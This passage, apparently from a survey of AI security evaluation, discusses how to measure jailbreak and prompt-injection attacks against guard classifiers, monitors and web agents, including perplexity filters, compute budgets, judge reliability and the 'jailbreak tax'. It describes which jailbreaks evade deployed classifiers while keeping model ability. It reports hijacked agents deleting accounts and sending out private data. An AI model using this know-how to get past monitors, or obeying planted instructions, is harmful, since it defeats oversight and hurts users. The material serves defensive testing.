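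The threat model of Boreiko and colleagues allows an attack only if every stretch of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of natural text meets. They also count the computing operations needed to find each attack. They ran five attacks on ten models with 300 harmful requests, first without the perplexity limit and then after adapting each attack to it.

| Attack | Designed to produce fluent text? | Original attack, no limit | Adapted attack, within limit |
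|---|---|---|---|
| PRS (random search) | No | 89% | 82% |
| GCG (follows gradients) | No | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Yes | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Yes | 10% | 10% |

Once adapted to the filter, PRS was still by far the most successful attack, and the filter lowered its success rate by only seven points on average. The original versions of PRS and GCG almost never succeeded under the filter, so a tester who didn't adapt them would have concluded that fluent attacks are the main danger.

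A perplexity limit also doesn't constrain attackers who write fluently. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes a perplexity filter that flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent attacks, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

Tightening the limit has more effect, but it also rejects more natural text. In a small test on Llama 2 7B, PRS struggled to exceed 25% success when the threshold rejected one in twenty natural texts. Even the looser threshold rejected 29% of the harmful requests when they were translated into German and 69% when they were translated into Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English. Finnish speakers would presumably find a service with this filter almost unusable.

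Boreiko and colleagues also show that a limit on computation can make a filter look safer than it is. They compared their filter with one based on Llama 2's own perplexity. The adapted PRS attack succeeded 62% of the time against either filter, but needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the Llama 2 filter. With a cap on computation between those two amounts, the Llama 2 filter would have looked much safer than theirs. They call this a false sense of robustness.

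### Measuring what an attack costs

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much computation an attack takes. It counts the operations used by the target model, by any model that writes the attacks, and by the judge that checks the answers. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model reading 1,000 tokens uses about 16 trillion. The paper plots the share of harmful requests that succeed against the average number of operations used, and records the number at which half succeed.

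The experiments tested how well models refuse harmful requests and did not test monitors. The results for Qwen3-4B and SafeRL, a version with extra safety training, show how a ranking can depend on the attack. Compute is given in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B: success in ten steps | Cost to reach 50% | SafeRL: success in ten steps | Cost to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | not reached | 67% | 189 |
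| PAIR | 98% | 31 | 75% | 45 |
| Templates | 86% | 21 | 83% | 25 |

The safety training made the model much weaker against GCG. Against PAIR, the ordinary model held up better at low budgets and SafeRL at higher ones. An attacker who can choose would use whichever attack works best, which after ten steps succeeds 98% of the time against the ordinary model and 83% against SafeRL. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) reports similar instability in rankings of image classifiers, where nearly every defence changed rank when the limit on the size of changes was moved away from the benchmark's standard value.

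Each compute figure is for one known attack, so the minimum compute needed to break the model can only be the same or lower. For the final version of Tulu 3, another of the models, GCG needed 504 trillion operations to reach 50%, while simple templates needed 26 trillion. Testing only GCG would have overestimated the compute needed to break the model by a factor of about 20.

The attacker also doesn't do all of the measured computation. Reaching 50% with GCG took 20 times as much computation for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as for the half-billion version. But the larger model is about 15 times the size, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation, and the attack needed only slightly more passes. On a hosted service, the provider runs those passes.

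"Not reached" can also mean that the search was short. GCG's default settings use 256,000 forward passes per request, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). A search of ten steps with 128 candidates each uses about 1,280, or half a percent of that. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), adversarial training looked much more effective under a small search budget than under a larger one.

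*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead proposes estimating how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on a chosen share of harmful requests, such as 90%. Suppose one monitor has a 10% chance of missing any harmful request on each attempt, while a second always misses the same tenth of requests and always catches the rest. Both miss 10% on the first attempt. After 22 attempts per request, the first has missed about 90% of requests at least once, and the second still only 10%.

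Giving an attacker more attempts doesn't help if its search excludes the inputs that the monitor misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a guard classifier with a genetic search that combined sentences from a fixed pool of 30. The classifier cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. The fixed pool probably left out the kinds of wording that this classifier misses.

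### Can it be broken, or is it worth breaking?

Nasr and colleagues take their standard from cryptography, where a system can count as secure because breaking it would need more computation than anyone has. They argue that a defence doesn't meet that standard if a cluster of graphics processors can break it within a day, even if a day's computing is inconvenient for the attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply that real attackers have limited budgets and want a return on what they spend. In their view, defenders should try to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, and tests should measure how close defenders are to that goal.

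The two positions are compatible, because an operator can want to know both whether a monitor can be beaten and how much effort that takes. Running GCG on 200 requests took Ehghaghi and colleagues three to ten hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. In the AgentDojo tests, the median number of queries to a first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the agent and the defence. This much effort would not stop someone who wants help with a weapon. It might matter to a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message, unless one successful wording works for the whole campaign.

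The argument that an attack takes too much time or computation is stronger when capable people have tried hard to find an easier one and failed. A red-teamer needed 30 hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production classifiers. That figure is more informative than the number of operations a standard attack requires, because the red-teamer was free to use any method against that particular system.

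### When a limit is justified

A limit belongs in a test if the deployed system enforces it, if the payload requires it, or if there is good evidence that real attackers face it.

A perplexity limit meets the first condition only if the service runs a perplexity filter. The tester should then keep that filter on, as with filters that remove comments from code, and adapt the attacks to it.

A query cap may have little effect even when it is enforced. In the AgentDojo tests, most of the search's successes came well before the limit of 800 queries, whereas a cap of ten would have blocked more than half of those successes in every setting. An attacker can also search for text that passes PromptGuard, PIGuard or Protect AI's detector without querying the target service, because all three are free to download.

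Attacks work less well when the attacker practises on a different model. When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG attacks on a small Qwen2.5 model and tried them on a larger Qwen3 model, 15% succeeded, and the success rate levelled off as the budget grew. A cap on queries therefore probably protects a secret monitor better than a published one, though a stronger attack might transfer better.

Limits that come from the payload are the safest to impose, because a real attacker can't escape them either. One example is Nasr and colleagues' rule that the agent must carry out the planted task. But Alotaibi and Ahmed's study restricted its genetic search to the same 30 sentences, a limit that no payload required.

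A claim that attackers face a limit in practice needs evidence for the specific number. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same number of queries because queries cost money and repeated suspicious ones may attract attention. Both are sensible reasons for a limit, but they don't establish whether it should be 20 queries or 2,000. A tester could decide that using prices, records of past attacks and how quickly the operator closes accounts. The same evaluation limits attackers to a single message, which makes the comparison between attacks fairer, although users of most chat services can send more than one.

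When that evidence is missing, testers can publish results for a range of budgets instead of choosing one. *AdversariaLLM* records queries, elapsed time and computing operations separately for each attack, so an operator who knows that accounts close after 50 messages can use the result for 50 queries. An operator with no such rule can use the result for the largest budget tested.

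## When does a missed detection count as a successful attack?

When a monitor passes an altered item, testers know only that the item's score fell below the threshold. The attack succeeds only if the item is still harmful, the target model or program can still use it, and it has the effect the attacker wanted.

An attack can fail any of these checks. Suppose someone disguises a dangerous question by translating it into a rare language. The translation may lose the detail that made the question dangerous. If the detail survives, the model may be too weak in that language to give more than a vague answer. Even a detailed answer may be wrong, and then the attacker's plan won't work.

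Malware researchers can test for most such failures by running the altered program in a sandbox. Nobody can responsibly follow a model's weapons instructions to see whether they work, so jailbreak researchers either ask a human or automatic judge to rate the answer or measure how well the model answers harmless questions disguised in the same way.

### Three success rates from one test

In an invented test, an attack produces 200 altered items. Testers check each one and find that 150 kept their payload. The monitor passes 120 of the 200, including 80 that kept their payload.

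| | Payload kept | Payload lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the monitor | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

If every pass counts as a success, the rate is 120/200, or 60%. This measures how often the attack's output gets past the monitor, whether or not that output is useful. It is the best figure testers can report if they haven't checked the payloads, and it is an upper bound on the true share of successful attempts.

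If only working attacks count, the rate is 80/200, or 40%. This is the attacker's chance of success per attempt, so it is useful for comparing attacks. At this rate, an attacker needs an average of 2.5 attempts to succeed once.

The monitor missed 80 (53%) of the 150 items that kept their payload. Because these are the items it should have flagged, this miss rate is the right figure for comparing monitors on the same items. It is also the success rate of an attacker who can check each item privately and submits only those that kept their payload.

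Counting every pass as a successful attack can favour the wrong monitor. The 50 items without a payload are harmless, so the monitor was right to pass 40 of them. A second monitor that missed the same 80 working attacks but flagged all 50 harmless items would pass only 40% of items instead of 60%. It would look better, but it would stop no more harm and raise more false alarms.

These rates also differ from *M*(*A*), the miss rate under attack, which counts each original request once. If the 200 items are five versions each of 40 requests, the 80 successes could all come from 16 requests or could include at least one version of each request. *M*(*A*) for these versions could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

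### From refusals to useful answers

Many early jailbreak tests counted any answer that wasn't an explicit refusal as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. Most of the answers they got were vacuous or incoherent.

The test questions caused errors too. In one popular set, 24 of 520 prompts asked for bomb-making instructions, so a single weakness could be counted many times. Other sets included questions that no model could answer, or that models answered without any jailbreak. Souly and colleagues assembled 313 questions that leading models refused and that had checkable answers.

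Their automatic judge first decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is. With *r* equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings *s* and *c* rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1, the score is

$$\text{score}=(1-r)\times\frac{s+c}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for how convincing it is has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.25, so it scores 0.5.

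Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, at about the same time. It came with its own judge, a version of Llama 2 13B that is trained to decide whether a response is harmful and outputs only yes or no.

Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses, which four models produced under 17 jailbreaks. The table shows how far each judge's average score was from the human average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), using only responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

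| Judge | Average difference from people | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with an earlier set of instructions | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, using GPT-4o mini | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, using a small trained model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Searching for refusal phrases greatly overstated the jailbreaks' success and ranked them largely in the wrong order. Someone who used this method to pick the best jailbreak would often have picked one that produced poor answers.

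Most of the 37 jailbreaks in the full test scored low, but choosing the best one for each question gave average scores of 0.95 to 0.99 on three models. This supports the rule of taking the best attack for each item, although the highest of 37 scores will sometimes be one that an imperfect judge set too high.

Under the instructions reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge must also give the higher rating when in doubt. This evidently did little harm in the 2024 comparison, where the average difference was 0.01. A larger limitation is that the score measures only whether the model gave a usable-looking answer, and a convincing answer can be wrong.

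### Judges on attacked outputs

An automatic judge that agrees with people on one set of responses may not agree with them on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, including HarmBench's, on responses from four open-weight models under five attacks. People had labelled 6,642 of these responses. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. HarmBench's classifier, for example, was right between 45% of the time (on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unaltered requests) and 58% of the time (on Gemma 27B's).

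Changing the judges' thresholds didn't solve the problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that one judge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack. Combining several judges didn't solve it either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

These results apply to an unusually hard sample. To save labelling effort, the researchers kept only responses that StrongREJECT's small trained model had rated as harmful, which removed most plain refusals. Suppose a judge correctly labels all 900 obvious refusals in a set of 1,000 responses, but only half of the other 100. Its accuracy is 95%, which would look excellent in an ordinary validation test, but the attack success rate depends on the 100 difficult responses. The high agreement in earlier studies and the near-random results here can therefore both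 be correct.

The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless labelled responses, but puts the percentages at 78% harmful and 22% harmless, which is the reverse of what the counts imply. The counts are probably right, since the paper also reports that responses become less common as the ratings become more harmful. If so, about 78% of the responses that StrongREJECT's small model had accepted were harmless in people's judgment.

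Attacks that make many attempts benefit most when a judge mistakes harmless responses for harmful ones. Best-of-N, for example, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge labels any response harmful. A judge that mislabels one harmless response in 1,000 would label about ten of the 10,000 responses harmful, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of accepted responses that people also labelled harmful. In the invented test, counting every pass as a success amounts to using a judge with 67% precision (80/120), so the corrected success rate is 60% × 67% = 40%. On one small model, the correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

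This correction removes false successes but can't restore real ones that the judge rejected, because nobody labelled the rejected responses. It also underestimates attack success when the judge has accepted several responses to the same request, since only one needs to be truly harmful. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several accepted responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

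Human labelers also counted a response as harmful if the model complied with the request, even if its instructions would fail in practice. Counting only responses with instructions that work would lower the success rates further.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It confirms that the choice of judge can change a study's conclusions, but StrongREJECT performed consistently well on both of the paper's datasets and HarmBench's classifier remained competitive. A judge's reliability evidently depends on the responses it judges. Testers who want a trustworthy rate therefore need people to label a random sample of their own attack's outputs, including some that the judge rejected.

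### Conditional rates at a fixed false positive rate

In their monitor evaluation, *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) report their main results in the same way as the 53% in the invented test. They fine-tune a model so that its activations move towards a secret direction, the key, whenever it gives a harmful response. The monitor measures how closely the activations match the key. The attacker knows the method but not the key, and never sees the monitor's verdicts.

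The researchers measure the share of harmful responses that a monitor fails to flag, so refusals and useless answers don't count for or against it. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of harmless responses. The table shows the results for two versions of AutoDAN, an automated search for jailbreaks. The adaptive version also searches for responses that a substitute monitor misses.

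| Monitor | Missed, ordinary attack | Missed, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88% | 79% |
| Activation probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

The watermark would look much stronger without the fixed false positive rate. A random harmful response from the ordinary attack scored higher than a random harmless one 90% of the time, but the monitor missed 68% of harmful responses at the threshold it would actually use.

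Aremu and colleagues emphasise the adaptive results, where the watermark's miss rate is less than half that of the next-best monitor. But for every monitor except the probe, the adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary one. An attacker who knows about the watermark can still use the ordinary attack, so the watermark's 68% miss rate under that attack is a better estimate of what such an attacker could achieve than its 37% miss rate under the adaptive one.

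Conditional rates alone don't show which version an attacker would prefer, because they leave out how often each one gets a harmful response. If the ordinary attack got harmful responses from 10% of prompts and the adaptive attack from 30%, they would produce undetected harmful responses on 6.8% and 11.1% of prompts, respectively. The adaptive attack would then be more dangerous despite its lower conditional rate.

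In another test, the researchers looked for prompts that got harmful responses past four monitors with different keys, then tried those prompts against a fifth. Of 1,000 candidates, 16 worked against all four monitors, and 6 of those 16 also worked against the fifth. That is 37.5% of the prompts tried against the fifth monitor (95% confidence interval 18% to 61%), but 0.6% of all candidates.

Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. An attacker could run the first stage privately and submit only the 16 survivors, so the operator of the fifth monitor should expect to miss over a third of what arrives. The 0.6% rate reflects how much work the attacker did beforehand.

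A third test reused attacks built on a different model without changing them. AutoDAN got harmful responses from an unmonitored model in 31.7% of attempts, and undetected harmful responses from the watermarked model in 0.5%. If both models had complied equally often, the monitor would have missed only 1.6% of harmful responses, far fewer than in the other tests. The fine-tuning that adds the watermark may therefore have made the model comply less often, so detection may explain only part of the drop.

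All these figures depend on which responses count as harmful, and the researchers used two other models to decide. A judge model's mistakes change both the numerator and the denominator of the conditional miss rate. In the invented test, suppose the judge wrongly labels half of the broken items as harmful, 20 that passed and 5 that the monitor flagged. The conditional miss rate becomes 100/175, or 57%, instead of 53%, because harmless items that passed are counted as misses.

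### Measuring what a jailbreak costs the attacker

Even a perfect judge of harmfulness may be unable to tell whether complex scientific instructions are correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions on mathematics or biology, through instructions or fine-tuning. Then they used jailbreaks to get answers and checked whether the answers were right.

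They also tested safeguards that a company had built. They reworded school mathematics problems to involve topics such as bombs or drug trafficking, without changing the arithmetic, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused them. To check that the rewording alone didn't confuse the model, they made a parallel set about harmless but unusual subjects such as unicorns.

The jailbreak tax is the relative loss of accuracy. Let *B* be the original model's accuracy and *J* the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answered. Then

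$$\text{tax}=\frac{B-J}{B}$$

All eight jailbreaks got some answers, but the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request, caused one of the largest losses. It reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%, which would cut a score of 94% to about 8%. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, and the jailbreaks tested on that model reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

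Training a model to refuse had not damaged its ability to answer. When the researchers reversed the refusal training, or countered the instruction to refuse, the models regained nearly all their accuracy, so the loss must come from the jailbreaks. Some of PAIR's loss may come from changes to the question, in which case the model was answering a different question. The researchers also ran a version that told the rewriting model to change only the context around the question.

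Because *J* includes only questions that the model answered, testers need both the tax and the success rate to judge a jailbreak. Suppose one jailbreak gets answers to 20% of questions with no loss of accuracy, while another gets answers to all of them but reduces accuracy by 91%. The first gives the attacker 20% of the original model's correct answers, and the second gives only 9%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between a jailbreak's success rate and its tax, so testers can't estimate one from the other.

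They also found no sign that the tax is smaller for larger models. It stayed similarly high for most attacks across the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Harder mathematics problems didn't consistently increase it.

### Newer models lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), a study from Anthropic, reached a different conclusion about capable models. The researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

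Under the jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5, the least capable model in the study, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, and Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. The table shows each model's accuracy without a jailbreak and its average across the jailbreaks.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5, no jailbreak | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 (max), no jailbreak | Opus 4.6 (max), jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
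| Hard science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology (VCT) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| DNA cloning | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Most of Opus 4.6's average loss comes from the cloning questions, where it lost about a quarter of its accuracy. Its average loss on the other four sets was 3.5%. The model's remaining ability also matters more to an attacker than the percentage it lost. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort still did better on every set than Sonnet 4.5, a less capable model, did without a jailbreak.

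The two studies used different kinds of jailbreak, which may explain why their results for capable models conflict. In the Anthropic study, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks encode the request, and stronger models were better at decoding it. PAIR and similar attacks rewrite the request instead, and even a stronger model can't recover a detail that the rewriting removed. The models tested also differ greatly, since Nikolić and colleagues used none close to Opus 4.6.

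Zhu and colleagues then used 25 harmful biology questions to measure how often each jailbreak got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers. The strongest, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got through 92–100% of the time on three protected models and reduced their accuracy by less than 5%. The next best got through 84% of the time on two of the models, reducing accuracy by 10–14%. Some elaborate ciphers also evaded the classifiers more than half the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Most of the other jailbreaks almost never got through.

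The researchers compared 135 variants of the strongest attack and found no trade-off between evading the classifier reliably and preserving accuracy. Variants that the classifier scored as less suspicious caused no greater loss of accuracy than the others.

The evasion rate and the accuracy loss come from different questions. An exchange counted as evasion if the classifiers didn't block it, so even a refusal would have counted, and accuracy was measured on questions that were not themselves harmful. Together, the two results are strong evidence that this attack yields useful harmful answers, but the 92–100% evasion rate doesn't measure how often it does, so it is more like the 60% in the invented test than the 40%.

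The losses were larger in preliminary tests on agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40% on open-ended biology tasks that required searches and delegation to other agents, compared with 8–15% on the question sets. The losses from individual jailbreaks ranged from under 2% to 76%, but these figures are rough because each jailbreak was tested on only 30 tasks.

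That 40% figure could be too high or too low for a real attacker. The encoded jailbreaks were meant to keep the agent's work disguised throughout, but between a quarter and three quarters of it appeared in plain text, where a monitor could have flagged it. The figure might be higher if the work stayed fully disguised. But the researchers tried only one way of adapting each jailbreak to agents, and a skilled attacker might find one that lowers the figure.

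Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss of ability in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The advice is sound because a safety case has to cover the best attack anyone might use, and at least one known attack barely reduces the model's ability. Testers can still reject a particular attack if they have found its answers useless, as Cunningham and colleagues did, but they would be wrong to assume a loss that nobody has measured for the model, jailbreak and task being tested.

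### Diverting an agent and completing the attack

When the payload is an action, testers can check the third condition directly by looking at what changed. *WASP* (Evtimov and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that use websites. A user gives the agent a simple job, such as posting a comment, on a copy of a software-development site or a discussion forum. The attacker plants instructions for the agent on the site, but can write only where an ordinary user could, such as in a forum post.

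The benchmark records whether the attack diverted the agent from the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved (for example, deleting a project or changing the user's email address). A language model judges the first from the agent's reasoning and actions, and a program checks the second. The table shows results for three models, each tested on 84 cases.

| Model running the agent | Diverted | Completed the attacker's goal |
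|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% |

Attacks often diverted the agents, but the agents then clicked the wrong things, forgot their new instructions or went back to the user's task. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". It seems unlikely to last as models become more capable, since o1 completed the attack in 14 of the 72 cases where it was diverted, and GPT-4o in only 1 of 27. However, the agents used different software to operate the browser, so the models' ability may not explain the whole difference.

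Low completion rates on this benchmark have other causes too. *ceLLMate* (2025) criticises the benchmark's fixed attacks as too weak to test defences rigorously. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can post the comment the user requested without reading the text that contains the attack, in which case it hasn't resisted the attack. The researchers therefore changed the user's task so that the right comment depended on that text.

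Results from 2026 suggest that some newer agents do complete the attacker's task. In *MUZZLE* (2026), GPT-4o often returned to the user's task partway through an attack, while GPT-4.1 tended to complete the attack. When the goal was to delete the user's account, GPT-4.1 did so in four of five runs. *IterInject* (2026) measures finding private data and sending it to the attacker separately. One model found the data in 75% of cases and sent it in 44.5%, but for two others the gap was only about two percentage points.

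Some attacks hardly ever divert the newest models. In *ANGLER* (2026), fake pop-ups got agents to engage in 52.4% of cases overall and achieved the attacker's goal in 17.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with pop-ups and similar page changes at most 5.4% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at most 2.3%. But direct prompt injection achieved the attacker's goal about a third of the time against both models.

More capable models can therefore be better at completing a hijacked task but also better at ignoring the hijacking, depending on how their developers trained them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which resistance to attack depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. The competition's success rates are the number of successful submissions divided by the number of all participants' chats, including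 those never submitted, so exploratory attempts lower the rates.

The size of the gap also depends on what the attacker wants. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if a program confirms that it achieved its goal, and allows up to 64 attempts per task. Attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 40.6% of the time, compared with 7.9% for attacks that had to change something in the application itself. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.4% and 28.5%. Averaging the two kinds of attack would hide this difference, which matters to anyone whose agent can spend money or delete files.

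If an evaluation counts only completed attacks, an agent monitor's measured performance depends on the agent's skill. Suppose an attack diverts an agent in 80 of 100 sessions and the monitor misses 20 of the 80. If the agent completes a quarter of the missed attacks, 5 succeed. If the operator then switches to an agent that completes three quarters, 15 succeed, even though the monitor still misses 20. Reporting both missed diversions and completed attacks lets the operator see this risk before switching.

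Some researchers count an attack as successful if it diverts the agent, even if the agent never completes the attacker's task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) does this to be cautious when testing a defence on WASP. The defence blocked every attack even by this standard, which is a stronger result than blocking every completed attack. The same standard would exaggerate the harm in a study of how much attackers can currently do.

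*ceLLMate* replaces the agent with 12 scripts that carry out WASP's attacks on the software-development site, as a fully hijacked and competent agent would, and checks whether its safeguard stops the actions. This works for a safeguard that applies fixed rules to an agent's actions, but a monitor that also reads the agent's reasoning would have to be tested with a real agent, because a script has no reasoning.
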